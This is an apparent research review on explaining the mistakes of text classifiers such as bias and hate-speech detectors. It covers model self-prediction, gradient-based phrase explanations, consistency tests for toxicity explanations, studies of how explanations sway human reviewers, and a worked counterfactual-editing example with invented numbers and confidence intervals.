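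*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined unexpected behaviour in real conversations and found no such advantage. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function called "randomNum(max, min)". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. The names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model, because the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

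Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a target model's behaviour. The model making the prediction read the conversation, including the target's response, and the proposed edit. They trained each model on 23,944 examples from experiments with such edits to its own prompts and, separately, on the same number for the other model. For both targets, the other model did as well on new examples as the target did when predicting its own behaviour.

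### Why the results differ

The two studies used the same pair of models, so the difference in results must come from the tasks or the training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested one kind of edit, removing a hint, and required the explainer to predict both whether the answer changed and what the new answer was. Karvonen and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about a wide range of edits. Their explainers could also read the target's response, which may have given a model explaining a different model much of the information it would otherwise have lacked.

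Karvonen and colleagues are unsure of the reason, but they suggest that the effect may be fragile. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, an earlier team led by Binder found that a model could predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on the same data. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that Binder's team found no advantage when the questions were about hints. Another possibility is that models first have to learn how the target generally behaves, and that 24,000 examples are too few on such varied tasks for anything subtler to show.

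Other recent results are just as divided. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (correlation 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). The models seemed to describe how AI systems usually behave. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports evidence for privileged access of a different kind. Training a model to explain itself also changed its behaviour somewhat, and its explanations matched the new behaviour better than the old behaviour that the training data was based on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* offers what seems a fair summary, that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

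### What this means for a small classifier

If models explain their own errors better than outside models can, an encoder's errors will be harder to explain than those of a model that can write, and using a larger outside model won't necessarily make up the difference. If Karvonen and colleagues' result holds more widely, an outside model can explain the errors as well as the classifier itself could, provided it learns from records of the classifier's behavior. Both studies suggest collecting such records, for example by editing many posts and noting when the encoder's label changes. The usual practice is to give a large model only one post and one label.

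An outside model may already explain a small prompted classifier's judgements better than the classifier itself does. One of Karvonen and colleagues' tests used posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, each followed by the user's own opinion. Qwen3-8B judged each post and was then asked whether removing the opinion would have changed its judgement. Without training, it always answered yes, so its answers were uninformative. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that only read the exchange, answered yes in 67% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 12% of those where it hadn't. After training on its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% and 9% of these cases, respectively.

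Even with a whole conversation to read, Opus, the outside model, was correct only about three-quarters of the time on the more varied edits to Gemma's prompts. An encoder outputs only a label, which gives an outside model much less evidence, so guesses about its errors could well be worse.

An outside model can also test its guesses. To produce their data, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus propose causes and test each by editing the prompt, usually with 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour. An investigation cost about one to two dollars, and a cheaper model could do it for less than a tenth of that. Running the edited texts through an encoder would cost almost nothing. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) also uses edits to explain a classifier based on BERT, partly because they require no knowledge of its internals.

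The results of such experiments are more reliable than the explanations that come with them. Karvonen and colleagues found many of the written explanations compelling but expected them to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they scored their explainers using only the measured effects of the edits.

### Explanations computed from the classifier's internals

Developers who have the encoder's parameters can also examine its activations, but just describing what they represent may not help. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus three tools that describe a model's activations in words or as lists of concepts, and none improved its predictions about Gemma. In 479 cases where the edited feature caused the behaviour, one tool's output stated this only 3 times. The outputs often mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but Opus had to guess whether one had caused the other.

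Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, measure the effect directly. Their method, FaithTrace, explains why an image classifier chose a label, using phrases such as "orange mottled plumage". It has four steps:

1. Language models propose 130 phrases that might explain the label. Of these, 100 come from the name of the label alone and 30 from the label and the image together.
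2. A linear mapping connects the classifier's activations to CLIP, a separate model that represents images and phrases in the same numerical space, so that an image lies close to phrases that describe it.
3. For each phrase, the method finds the direction in the classifier's activations that most quickly makes the image more similar to the phrase.
4. It calculates how fast the score for the chosen label rises in that direction, and returns the phrases with the highest values.

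The quantity in the last step is a directional derivative:

influence = [*g*(*z* + *δu*) − *g*(*z*)] ÷ *δ*, for a very small *δ*

Here *z* is the list of activations for the image, *g*(*z*) is the score for the chosen label, and *u* is the phrase's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose *z* has only two numbers, and the score rises by 3 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. A phrase with the direction (0.8, 0.6) has an influence of 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. One with the direction (−0.6, 0.8) has an influence of −1, so making the image more like that phrase would lower the score.

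Yamauchi and colleagues tested the method on 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. At most 2% of its phrases had a negative influence on the label they were supposed to explain. The rate was 25% to 50% for an older method that chooses the phrases most similar to the image. Many of the older method's phrases apparently described the image well but had nothing to do with the mistake.

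In one of these images, the classifier had labelled a jay as a little blue heron. Older methods gave "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior" as explanations, which would fit many pictures of birds. FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat". Most of the training images of little blue herons show wetlands, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the background instead of the bird. Someone reviewing a bias classifier would want this kind of explanation, because it identifies a shortcut that a description of the bird would leave out.

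The scores are weaker evidence than they look. FaithTrace chooses phrases by their influence, and the main test measures that same influence, so a good score was almost certain. The second test isn't independent either, because it pushes the activations further in the same directions. Yamauchi and colleagues didn't report whether the label changes when the jay appears against a different background. Until someone tests that, the wetland's role in the mistake remains a well-supported hypothesis. The derivative also shows what would raise the classifier's score further, which isn't always what raised it originally. The method can only find causes that are among its 130 phrases.

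All of these experiments used images. The closest work on text is *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, which calculated the same kind of derivative in three RoBERTa-based abuse classifiers. The researchers represented the idea of describing a protected group with negative emotion by generating short sentences from a template that combined a group with an emotion word. They then trained a linear classifier to separate RoBERTa's activations for these sentences from those for random texts, which gave them a direction in activation space for the idea.

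The researchers compared the results with a simpler test of whether the classifiers could distinguish hateful sentences of the form "[group] are disgusting" from objections such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." One classifier, trained on tweets, did no better than guessing on average across all possible cut-offs for its "abusive" label. The other two did slightly better. They report that the derivatives led to similar conclusions about which classifiers relied too much on negative emotion. These conclusions describe a classifier's general behaviour and don't explain why it mislabelled a particular post.

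A version of FaithTrace for single posts would need a replacement for CLIP. This could be a model that represents both posts and short descriptions as lists of numbers, with a linear mapping from the encoder's activations to those lists. Such models tend to capture a text's topic better than its implications, so a direction for "mentions women" would probably be more reliable than one for "implies that women are less competent".

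The list of candidate phrases would also have to be broader. A language model given only the label "biased" will propose insults and stereotypes, but probably not spelling mistakes, exclamation marks or the word "accordion". Some candidates should therefore come from the training data, such as words that are much more common under one label than the other.

With such a list, the method could help with false negatives, which are hard to study by deleting words. For the flute post, the developer would calculate which changes to the activations raise the score for "biased". Moving them towards "mentions an accordion" should raise it, but moving them towards "accuses someone of theft" should not. The developer could then check the calculation by replacing the flute in the post with an accordion.

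## Does a sensible explanation show that the model understands social bias?

People who read a good explanation of a label tend to conclude that the stated reason caused the label and that the model understands what social bias is. Either conclusion can be true without the other. If the accordion classifier could report "The post contains the word 'accordion'", the report would give the real cause of the label and show that the classifier has no grasp of prejudice. Another model might recognise prejudice reliably and still give the wrong reason for a particular label.

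Testing the second conclusion requires a definition of understanding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes functional understanding as, roughly, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, and distinguishes it from human understanding, which involves experience. This section is only about functional understanding. One good explanation is weak evidence of it, because models can also argue for whichever answer someone requests. Testing whether a model uses the same idea when the question changes gives better evidence.

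### Can models stand by their reasons?

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested this on toxicity, a broader category than social bias that also includes swearing and personal attacks. They treated each explanation as an argument for a label and checked whether the model would stand by it. The test has three stages, each in a new conversation:

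1. The model decides whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons. The prompt tells it to make them "non-redundant and jointly sufficient".
2. The researchers show the model the text and its full list, and ask whether any additional reason is required. They ask once about reasons in the text and once about outside knowledge. The model should answer no both times.
3. If the model called the text toxic, the researchers show it one of its reasons at a time and ask whether it needs more. If it called the text harmless, they show it the list with one reason missing.

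The third stage depends on a difference in how many reasons each label needs. According to Mothilal and colleagues, one good reason is enough to call a text toxic. Calling a text harmless requires ruling out every reason it might be toxic, so a list of reasons that omits "it contains no threat" is incomplete.

They tested three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Ministral-8B. Each model judged 1,024 texts from each of five datasets: CivilComments, HateXplain, RealToxicityPrompts, ImplicitToxicity and ToxiGen. Llama-70B rated its full list of reasons as complete in 89% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset and the question. Llama-8B did so in 34% to 67%, and usually gave extra reasons even after answering that none were needed. Ministral-8B almost never rated its list as complete.

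All four models had trouble with the third stage. The table gives the range across the five datasets:

| Model | One reason is enough for "toxic" | Missing reason is needed for "harmless" | Irrelevant answers to the one-reason question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 1–3% | 5–7% | 60–75% |
| Llama-8B | 73–81% | 12–28% | 0–1% |
| Llama-70B | 8–30% | 1–9% | 0% |
| Ministral-8B | 0% | 44–73% | 51–61% |

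The first two columns show how often the models gave the answer that Mothilal and colleagues consider correct. Ministral-8B's better result in the second column is probably accidental, because its outputs requested more reasons regardless of the label.

### Misunderstanding or a confusing question?

The test provides little evidence about whether Llama-3B and Ministral-8B understand toxicity. Most of their answers to the one-reason question ignored what the researchers had asked, often by repeating that the text was toxic. The models may understand toxicity but be unable to follow the question.

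Llama-70B did follow the question, and its answers are easier to defend than its scores suggest. The first prompt required reasons that were jointly sufficient and not redundant. Ordinarily, this means that every reason in the list is needed, so no single reason would be enough. As one would expect of such a list, Llama-70B usually answered that the full list was enough and that a single reason was not. Mothilal and colleagues, however, use "non-redundant" more loosely, for reasons that each add a different perspective.

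The logical standard also doesn't always suit toxicity, let alone social bias. An insinuation often combines parts that are harmless alone. A model might explain the post about the flute players and the biscuits by saying that it singles out flute players and tells people to hide their food. Neither reason is enough without the other. Mothilal and colleagues defend their rule as a precaution, because a moderator who demands several violations will let harmful texts through. That policy is sensible, but a model that applies a different one can still understand prejudice.

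The rule for harmless texts is even harder to accept. In one example, Llama-70B classified a film summary in which Indiana Jones fights Nazis as harmless. Its explanation listed the historical setting, the familiar idiom and the conventions of adventure films. Removing one of those reasons would not make the summary toxic. The researchers had also kept only texts that their datasets labelled toxic or scored above 0.5 for toxicity, so most "harmless" verdicts contradicted the dataset. Some of these results come from very few texts, including ten for Llama-8B on HateXplain.

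Two cases are more revealing than the averages. In the first, Llama-8B judged a comment that cursed a company executive and called for him to be "drawn and quartered" over a lost pension. When asked about each of its reasons separately, the model answered that the swearing and violent language were not enough to make the comment toxic, but that the mention of the lost pension was. The question was worded the same way both times, so the wording can't easily explain the difference. The model apparently had no stable criteria for what made the comment toxic.

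In the second case, Ministral-8B labelled as harmless a text claiming that there is scientific support for seeing science as a male endeavour. The model's explanation was that the text attacked nobody, discussed a scientific idea and promoted no harm. These would be good reasons for clearing many texts, but they don't address the stereotype about women. The model may have failed to detect the implication, or it may have treated "toxic" as meaning openly abusive. Asking it about stereotypes instead of toxicity would help distinguish between these two explanations.

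Mothilal and colleagues also conclude that the models' initial explanations were highly plausible. They base this on a score that combines a reason's similarity to the text (20%) with the model's confidence in writing it (80%):

confidence = exp(Σ *w*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave each word or piece of a word, and *w*ᵢ is a weight that is larger for words that matter more to the meaning. The weights add up to 1. A two-word reason with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has a confidence of 0.67. The models' average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. No reader judged the explanations. A model may write a stock phrase about harmful stereotypes with high confidence after almost any text that mentions a minority, so a confident explanation is poor evidence that the model understands the bias.

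### Do the quoted words matter?

A model that recognises an insinuation should be able to point to the words that carry it. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, check this by masking the words that an explanation quotes and measuring how far the model's estimated probability of hate moves, from *p* to *p*′. Their score for quotation faithfulness is

- |*p* − *p*′| if the model labelled the text hateful
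- 1 − |*p* − *p*′| if it labelled the text not hateful

If an explanation quotes "hide the good biscuits" and masking those words lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6. An explanation that quotes nothing, or the whole text, scores 0.

Hu and Lee tested seven models on six datasets, including 2,864 tweets from Latent Hatred, where the hate is implicit. The last column of the table is this report's estimate of how many tweets each model labelled hateful, calculated from the accuracy and F1 that Hu and Lee report.

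| Model | Quotation faithfulness | Accuracy | Labelled hateful (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 72.3% | 49% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.57 | 58.7% | 68% |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.53 | 64.9% | 55% |
| Gemma-9B | 0.49 | 47.3% | 90% |
| Gemma-27B | 0.44 | 48.5% | 89% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.28 | 43.3% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 40.3% | 97% |

The models that labelled fewer tweets hateful generally scored higher, partly because of the formula. A detector that called every tweet harmless and quoted words at random would score close to 1, because masking those words would change little. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on another dataset, HASOC, when the prompt included two examples. Its F1 was only 5.7%, so it missed almost all the hate, but its overall HateXScore was 0.933. The overall score averages quotation faithfulness with three other checks: whether the explanation states a conclusion, whether it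 names a protected group, and whether these elements fit together.

Mistral-7B's score is easier to interpret because the model labelled 97% of tweets hateful, when only 38% are. Although 73% of its explanations passed the check for naming a protected group, masking the words it quoted changed the probability by only about 0.2 on average. The rest of the tweet may still have carried the implication, but given how many tweets the model flags, it more likely responds very little to what any of them implies. Even if its explanations could point out an insinuation in each tweet, its labels don't show that it can tell which tweets contain one.

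Hu and Lee also had three annotators judge 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. The automatic score agreed with the annotators about quotations roughly as well as the annotators agreed with one another. This suggests that the words that look important in GPT-4o's explanations often are important. However, half of the sample was non-hateful, and the formula easily gives high scores in such cases.

When a model's label contradicted the dataset's, the annotators agreed with the model in 74.8% of cases if its explanation had an overall score above 0.5, but in only 22.7% if the score was lower. For example, Latent Hatred labels the tweet "hate white people" as not hateful, while Gemma-9B reasonably labeled it hateful. But the annotators had read the explanations, so a persuasive one may have swayed them.

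### Defining a concept and applying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues give a general reason to distrust good explanations. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every common misunderstanding.

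An interpretation *f* marks every possible example of a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* also agrees with it on every other example. This guarantee covers only interpretations that people actually have, so a model that misunderstands a concept in a way no person would could answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

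In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, then recognised that its own words did not rhyme. To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time on each of two tasks, writing an example of the concept and editing one. When they had to decide whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The reported failure rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

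The psychological concepts are closest to bias detection, though they concern errors of thought such as the sunk cost fallacy rather than prejudice. Models judged whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and 31% to 41% of their answers differed from the majority view of three experts. Most models did much better at writing their own examples, and experts accepted all of Claude 3.5's. The models' trouble with real posts may therefore come partly from ambiguity in the posts.

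*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human results for comparison. Both objections are strong. Without a human baseline, nobody knows how unusual a failure rate of 28% or 40% is. The post's author also criticises the doubling, but wrongly halves the rates for writing and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. The author still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would do better.

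A second experiment avoids some of these problems because it needs no expert labels. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a new session which was which. Overall, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, which reasons before answering, so this inconsistency is evidently not a fixed feature of language models. The same test would be easy to run on a bias detector by having it write a subtly prejudiced sentence and later asking it to label that sentence.

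The models in the study are now old, but newer ones also apply rules unevenly. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms a coloured grid. The models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles. But they succeeded at all five related tasks, such as writing the rule as a program and repairing a faulty example, for only 21% to 58%, though a single slip on any task was enough to fail.

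Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer fitted its program only 21.1% of the time. This low rate is not very surprising, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct rule. Writing the program was also among the hardest tasks, so the models' problem was not simply that they could define a rule but failed to apply it.

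A model's written reasoning sometimes contains relevant knowledge that the model doesn't use in its answer. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions. In some cases, a model's reasoning identified the problem but dismissed it, and the model accepted the definition. A reader could conclude from the reasoning that the model understood the term, or from the answer that it didn't.

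### People who misname their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of the studies, described in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, passers-by judged the quality of garments laid out in a row. The researchers had randomized the order, but people chose the garment on the far right much more often than its quality could explain. Nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in this situation name whatever seems a likely cause.

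The shoppers closely resemble the language models whose answers changed when researchers reordered the options, though their explanations never mentioned the order. The two conclusions need separate tests because the shoppers were wrong about what had influenced them but presumably knew what good clothing was. Likewise, an unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that a classifier lacks an understanding of prejudice.

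The parallel is weaker in the other direction. The shoppers had worn and bought clothes for years, so there were other reasons to think they understood quality. A language model is trained on many explanations of why remarks are offensive and can imitate them, so its fluent explanation is weaker evidence of understanding. The shoppers also explained their choices only after making them, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before answering. And researchers can give a model the same post hundreds of times with one word changed, but a shopper would remember the first attempt.

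Psychologists still dispute what the clothing study means. Some critics argued that people have access to their reasons under certain conditions. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. On that view, the shoppers may have reported their own thoughts correctly without being able to know why they had them. A model's chain of thought could have the same limitation.

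### The case for functional understanding

Someone who cares only about functional understanding can accept all of this and still see explanations as evidence. If a model's explanation of one label helps people predict its labels for new texts, the explanation must carry information about how the model behaves. Explanations helped observers do this for all 18 models in the simulatability tests, though only slightly on moral dilemmas. People judge one another's understanding similarly. A teacher, for example, credits a pupil with understanding a rule if the pupil can explain it and apply it to unfamiliar cases, without examining the pupil's brain or expecting a perfect score.

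This is a reasonable view, but prediction alone isn't enough, as the accordion classifier shows. The labels also have to follow the concept.

For a bias detector, the following results would together be good evidence of functional understanding:

- The detector flags the same insinuation in different words, including words that rarely appear in hateful posts.
- Its label changes when an edit removes the insinuation, and stays the same when an edit changes only the tone or spelling.
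- It distinguishes a writer who endorses a prejudice from one who quotes it to reject it.
- It can apply a newly described prejudice, such as the town's dislike of accordion players, which it can't have memorised.
- It recognises prejudiced sentences that it wrote itself in an earlier session.
- Its explanations predict these results, including the mistakes.

A detector's mistakes are especially useful for testing whether it understands bias. Suppose it clears a post and explains that the post attacked nobody. If it also clears other stereotypes that contain no attack, and flags them once someone adds an insult, it probably has a consistent but overly narrow idea of bias. A clearer definition in the prompt might correct that. If its labels for similar posts vary regardless of the reasons it gives, the explanation shows only that the model can write about bias.

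Researchers would need to set a realistic standard, because a detector that labels 90% of texts correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get all four versions of a post right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). They should therefore compare the model's results with those of people who are given the same posts but haven't seen the dataset's labels. Otherwise, many of the annotators who decided what counts as bias could fail the test of understanding.

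## How should explanations be used when people review a classifier's errors?

An explanation of a classifier's error is a guess about the cause that reviewers can test. Reviewers should decide whether the post is biased before they read any explanations, because explanations can change their minds about that.

### What explanations do to reviewers

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, measured how far explanations sway people's judgements. They chose 100 tweets from HateXplain, half of which had divided the original annotators. GPT-3 wrote one explanation of why each tweet was hateful and another of why it was not, so one of the two always argued against the dataset's label. The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the US. Three people rated each tweet in each condition, from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful):

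| Explanation shown | Average rating, harmless tweets | Average rating, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

A single explanation for the wrong label moved the average rating by 0.4 to 0.5 points, while showing explanations for both labels left it almost unchanged. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step, its arguments for the wrong label moved ratings by only 0.09 and 0.15 points, which could be chance. Perhaps weaknesses were easier to see in the longer arguments.

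Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict with an explanation differed from the majority verdict of the three people who had rated it without one. The figure measures changed verdicts, which aren't necessarily mistakes. Different people rated the tweets each time, so some verdicts would have changed anyway, and the study had no second group without explanations to show how many. The average ratings are better evidence that explanations persuade people.

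Showing both explanations reduced the harm but did not remove it. Verdicts changed least when both explanations were step-by-step arguments. However, these arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end.

Experiments on other tasks support showing people explanations both for and against a model's label, though this may have a drawback. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people who judged reviews agreed with a model's mistakes less often when they also saw an explanation against the model's answer. Their overall accuracy did not fall significantly. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found a similar benefit in fact-checking, but people did worse when the single explanation would have been correct.

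Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, tested whether explanations of a post's implied stereotype help people moderate it. They had 454 crowdworkers choose between four levels of moderation, from allowing a post to blocking it, for 30 posts from Social Bias Frames. Twenty of the posts were mistakes by a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier. The crowdworkers saw no explanation, the targeted group only, an explanation by GPT-3.5 or one by the researchers:

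| Explanation | Subtly offensive posts | Harmless posts that look offensive | Easy posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| By GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| By the researchers | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

People's overall accuracy was 61.8% both with and without GPT-3.5's explanations. The explanations were right for only six of the ten subtly offensive posts. GPT-3.5 explained one of the others, a joke implying that people in Alabama marry their relatives, as a harmless joke about two websites. Only 39.8% of people who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

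The researchers' explanations raised overall accuracy to 66.5%. But the researchers knew the right answers, and an explanation that names a group and a stereotype largely reveals the answer, so the gain doesn't show that people reasoned better. All three kinds of explanation also raised the median time per post from about 11 to 15 seconds.

Explanations can save professional moderators time, at least when most of the explanations are correct. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came without an explanation, a third with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with tags on the relevant words, showing, for example, which ones named the target and which made a dehumanising comparison. The tags saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post (standard error 0.32), or 7.4% of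 the usual 18.14 seconds. Quoting the rule saved no time, and most moderators looked at it only when in doubt.

The tags came from human annotations, and the researchers arranged for 80% of the explanations to be correct. The best automatic tagger had an F1 of only about 53%, so a moderator who relied on one might not save any time. Wrong tags did not significantly reduce the moderators' accuracy. Professionals who know a policy well may be harder to mislead than crowdworkers.

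People can also find reasoning sensible when they disagree with its conclusion. *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026) used Llama3-8B, which counts as a small classifier here, to identify the main angle of news stories about migration, such as economics or security. The model's choice matched the dataset's label for only 36% of 700 stories spread evenly across 14 angles.

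Ten annotators then read ten stories and chose an angle for each before they saw the model's reasoning. They rated how much sense the reasoning made, and the study reports an average of 4.1 out of 5, although the averages it lists for the ten stories have a mean of 3.9. For one story, all ten annotators had chosen a different angle from the model, but they still gave its reasoning an average of 3.6. Some said they would change their own choice after reading it.

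A reviewer who finds a chain of thought sensible has learned little about whether the label is right. This study was small and exploratory, however, and accepting the model's reasoning was not necessarily a mistake, since a news story can have several reasonable angles.

Readers notice some bad explanations. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators gave lower ratings to the content of explanations that justified wrong hate-speech labels, but still found the writing acceptably fluent. In a claim-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people reported using explanations somewhat less when the AI system was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%). Some said they had spotted errors because the explanation did not match the evidence.

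Reviewers can't tell what the classifier reacted to by comparing an explanation with the text. They have to experiment on the classifier to find out. None of these studies tested whether explanations help people work out why a classifier made a mistake.

### From an explanation to an experiment

A review could follow these steps:

1. Check the dataset's label. At least two people label each supposed error without seeing the classifier's label or an explanation, and set aside posts whose original label looks wrong or doubtful. The order matters because, in *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a language model's explanations agreed more with its labels. Zhang and colleagues removed mislabelled posts from their classifier's errors in this way before they began their experiment.
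2. Collect explanations, and ask for several possible causes of each error instead of one. Karvonen and colleagues gave two Claude models short descriptions of four puzzling behaviours whose causes other researchers had already proposed. Each model named the proposed cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. A good guess is easy to get, and the harder part is finding out which guess is right.
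3. Group the explanations by the cause they claim, and write down what each cause predicts. If the classifier misses posts because they are ironic, stating the same thing plainly should correct the label. "The classifier lacked context" predicts nothing until someone specifies the context. The number of explanations that cite a cause is weak evidence for it, because a language model may repeat the same guess for every post.
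4. State a rival cause that predicts a different result. Known shortcuts, such as a reliance on group names, are a good place to start.
5. Edit a random sample of the misclassified posts to test each cause. Decide beforehand how many posts to edit and what will count as a correction.
6. Make control edits, which reword posts without changing any of the suspected causes. Some labels will change after almost any edit, and the controls show how many.
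7. Repair the classifier in a way that should work only if the diagnosis is right.
8. Retest it on new posts.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated a similar sequence of guesses, edits and statistical tests to search for hidden biases. Reviewers with only a few dozen errors can do most of these steps by hand.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the town with a prejudice against musicians trains a new classifier, and it misses many biased posts. Most of the explanations give irony as the reason. A reviewer notices that many of the missed posts also avoid naming a group, and suggests this as an alternative cause. One such post reads, "Oh good, the squeezebox lot have moved in next door. I'll hide the biscuits."

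The reviewers draw three separate random samples of 60 missed posts and make one kind of edit to each sample:

| Edit | How the first sentence might change | Labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| State the irony plainly | "I'm sorry that the squeezebox lot have moved in next door." | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Name the group | "Oh good, the accordion players have moved in next door." | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Neutral rewording (control) | "Oh good, the squeezebox lot are our new neighbours." | 7 of 60 (12%) |

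Stating the irony plainly corrected nine labels, but the control, which only reworded the posts, corrected seven. Without the control, the irony explanation would look partly right. Stating the irony corrected 3 percentage points more of the posts than the control did, and naming the group corrected 52 points more.

The standard error shows how much such a difference would typically vary from one set of random samples to another. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formulas, which combine here as

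SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of labels corrected in the two samples, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of posts. For irony and the control, this gives

√(0.150 × 0.850 ÷ 60 + 0.117 × 0.883 ÷ 60) = 0.06,

or about 6 percentage points. For naming the group, it is about 7 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval:

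| Comparison with the control | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the irony plainly | 3 points | 6 points | −9 to 15 points |
| Name the group | 52 points | 7 points | 37 to 66 points |

The reviewers can conclude that naming the group has a large effect on this classifier's labels. They have found no evidence that stating the irony helps more than any other rewording, though it might help by up to 15 points. In a direct comparison, naming the group corrected 48 points more than stating the irony, with a standard error of about 8.

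The missing name can't explain every error, because 22 of the 60 posts were still mislabelled after the edit. Those 22 are worth a second round of explanations and tests.

Bowyer and colleagues warn that these intervals tend to be too narrow when samples are small. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a single share, they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Combining the Wilson intervals for naming the group and for the control gives an interval of about 35 to 64 points for the difference, so the conclusion stays the same, though it might not if the effect were much smaller.

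The reviewers could instead have made all three edits to the same 60 posts. This usually gives a more precise comparison and shows which edits correct each post. With separate samples, they know roughly how often naming the group helps, but not whether it would have corrected a particular post in the irony sample. If they used the same posts, they would need a formula for paired data, because the results for a single post are related.

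### Edits that change more than one thing

Naming the group in the squeezebox post also replaced slang with ordinary words. If the classifier had learned to treat slang as friendly chat, removing the slang alone could have corrected the label. "Oh good, the accordion lot have moved in next door" would be a better edit because it names the group and keeps some of the slang. The irony edit has a similar problem because it replaces a cheerful phrase with an unhappy one. If it had worked, the reviewers would not have known whether the classifier had trouble with irony or just reacted to negative words.

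Language models often make unrequested changes when they rewrite text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this with reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote film reviews to change whether they began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the score. One review began with a vowel and was full of typos. GPT-4o changed the opening but also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had made no difference.

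The method that Reber and colleagues propose is to compare the two rewrites with each other and leave out the original:

effect of a feature = score of the rewrite with the feature − score of the rewrite without it

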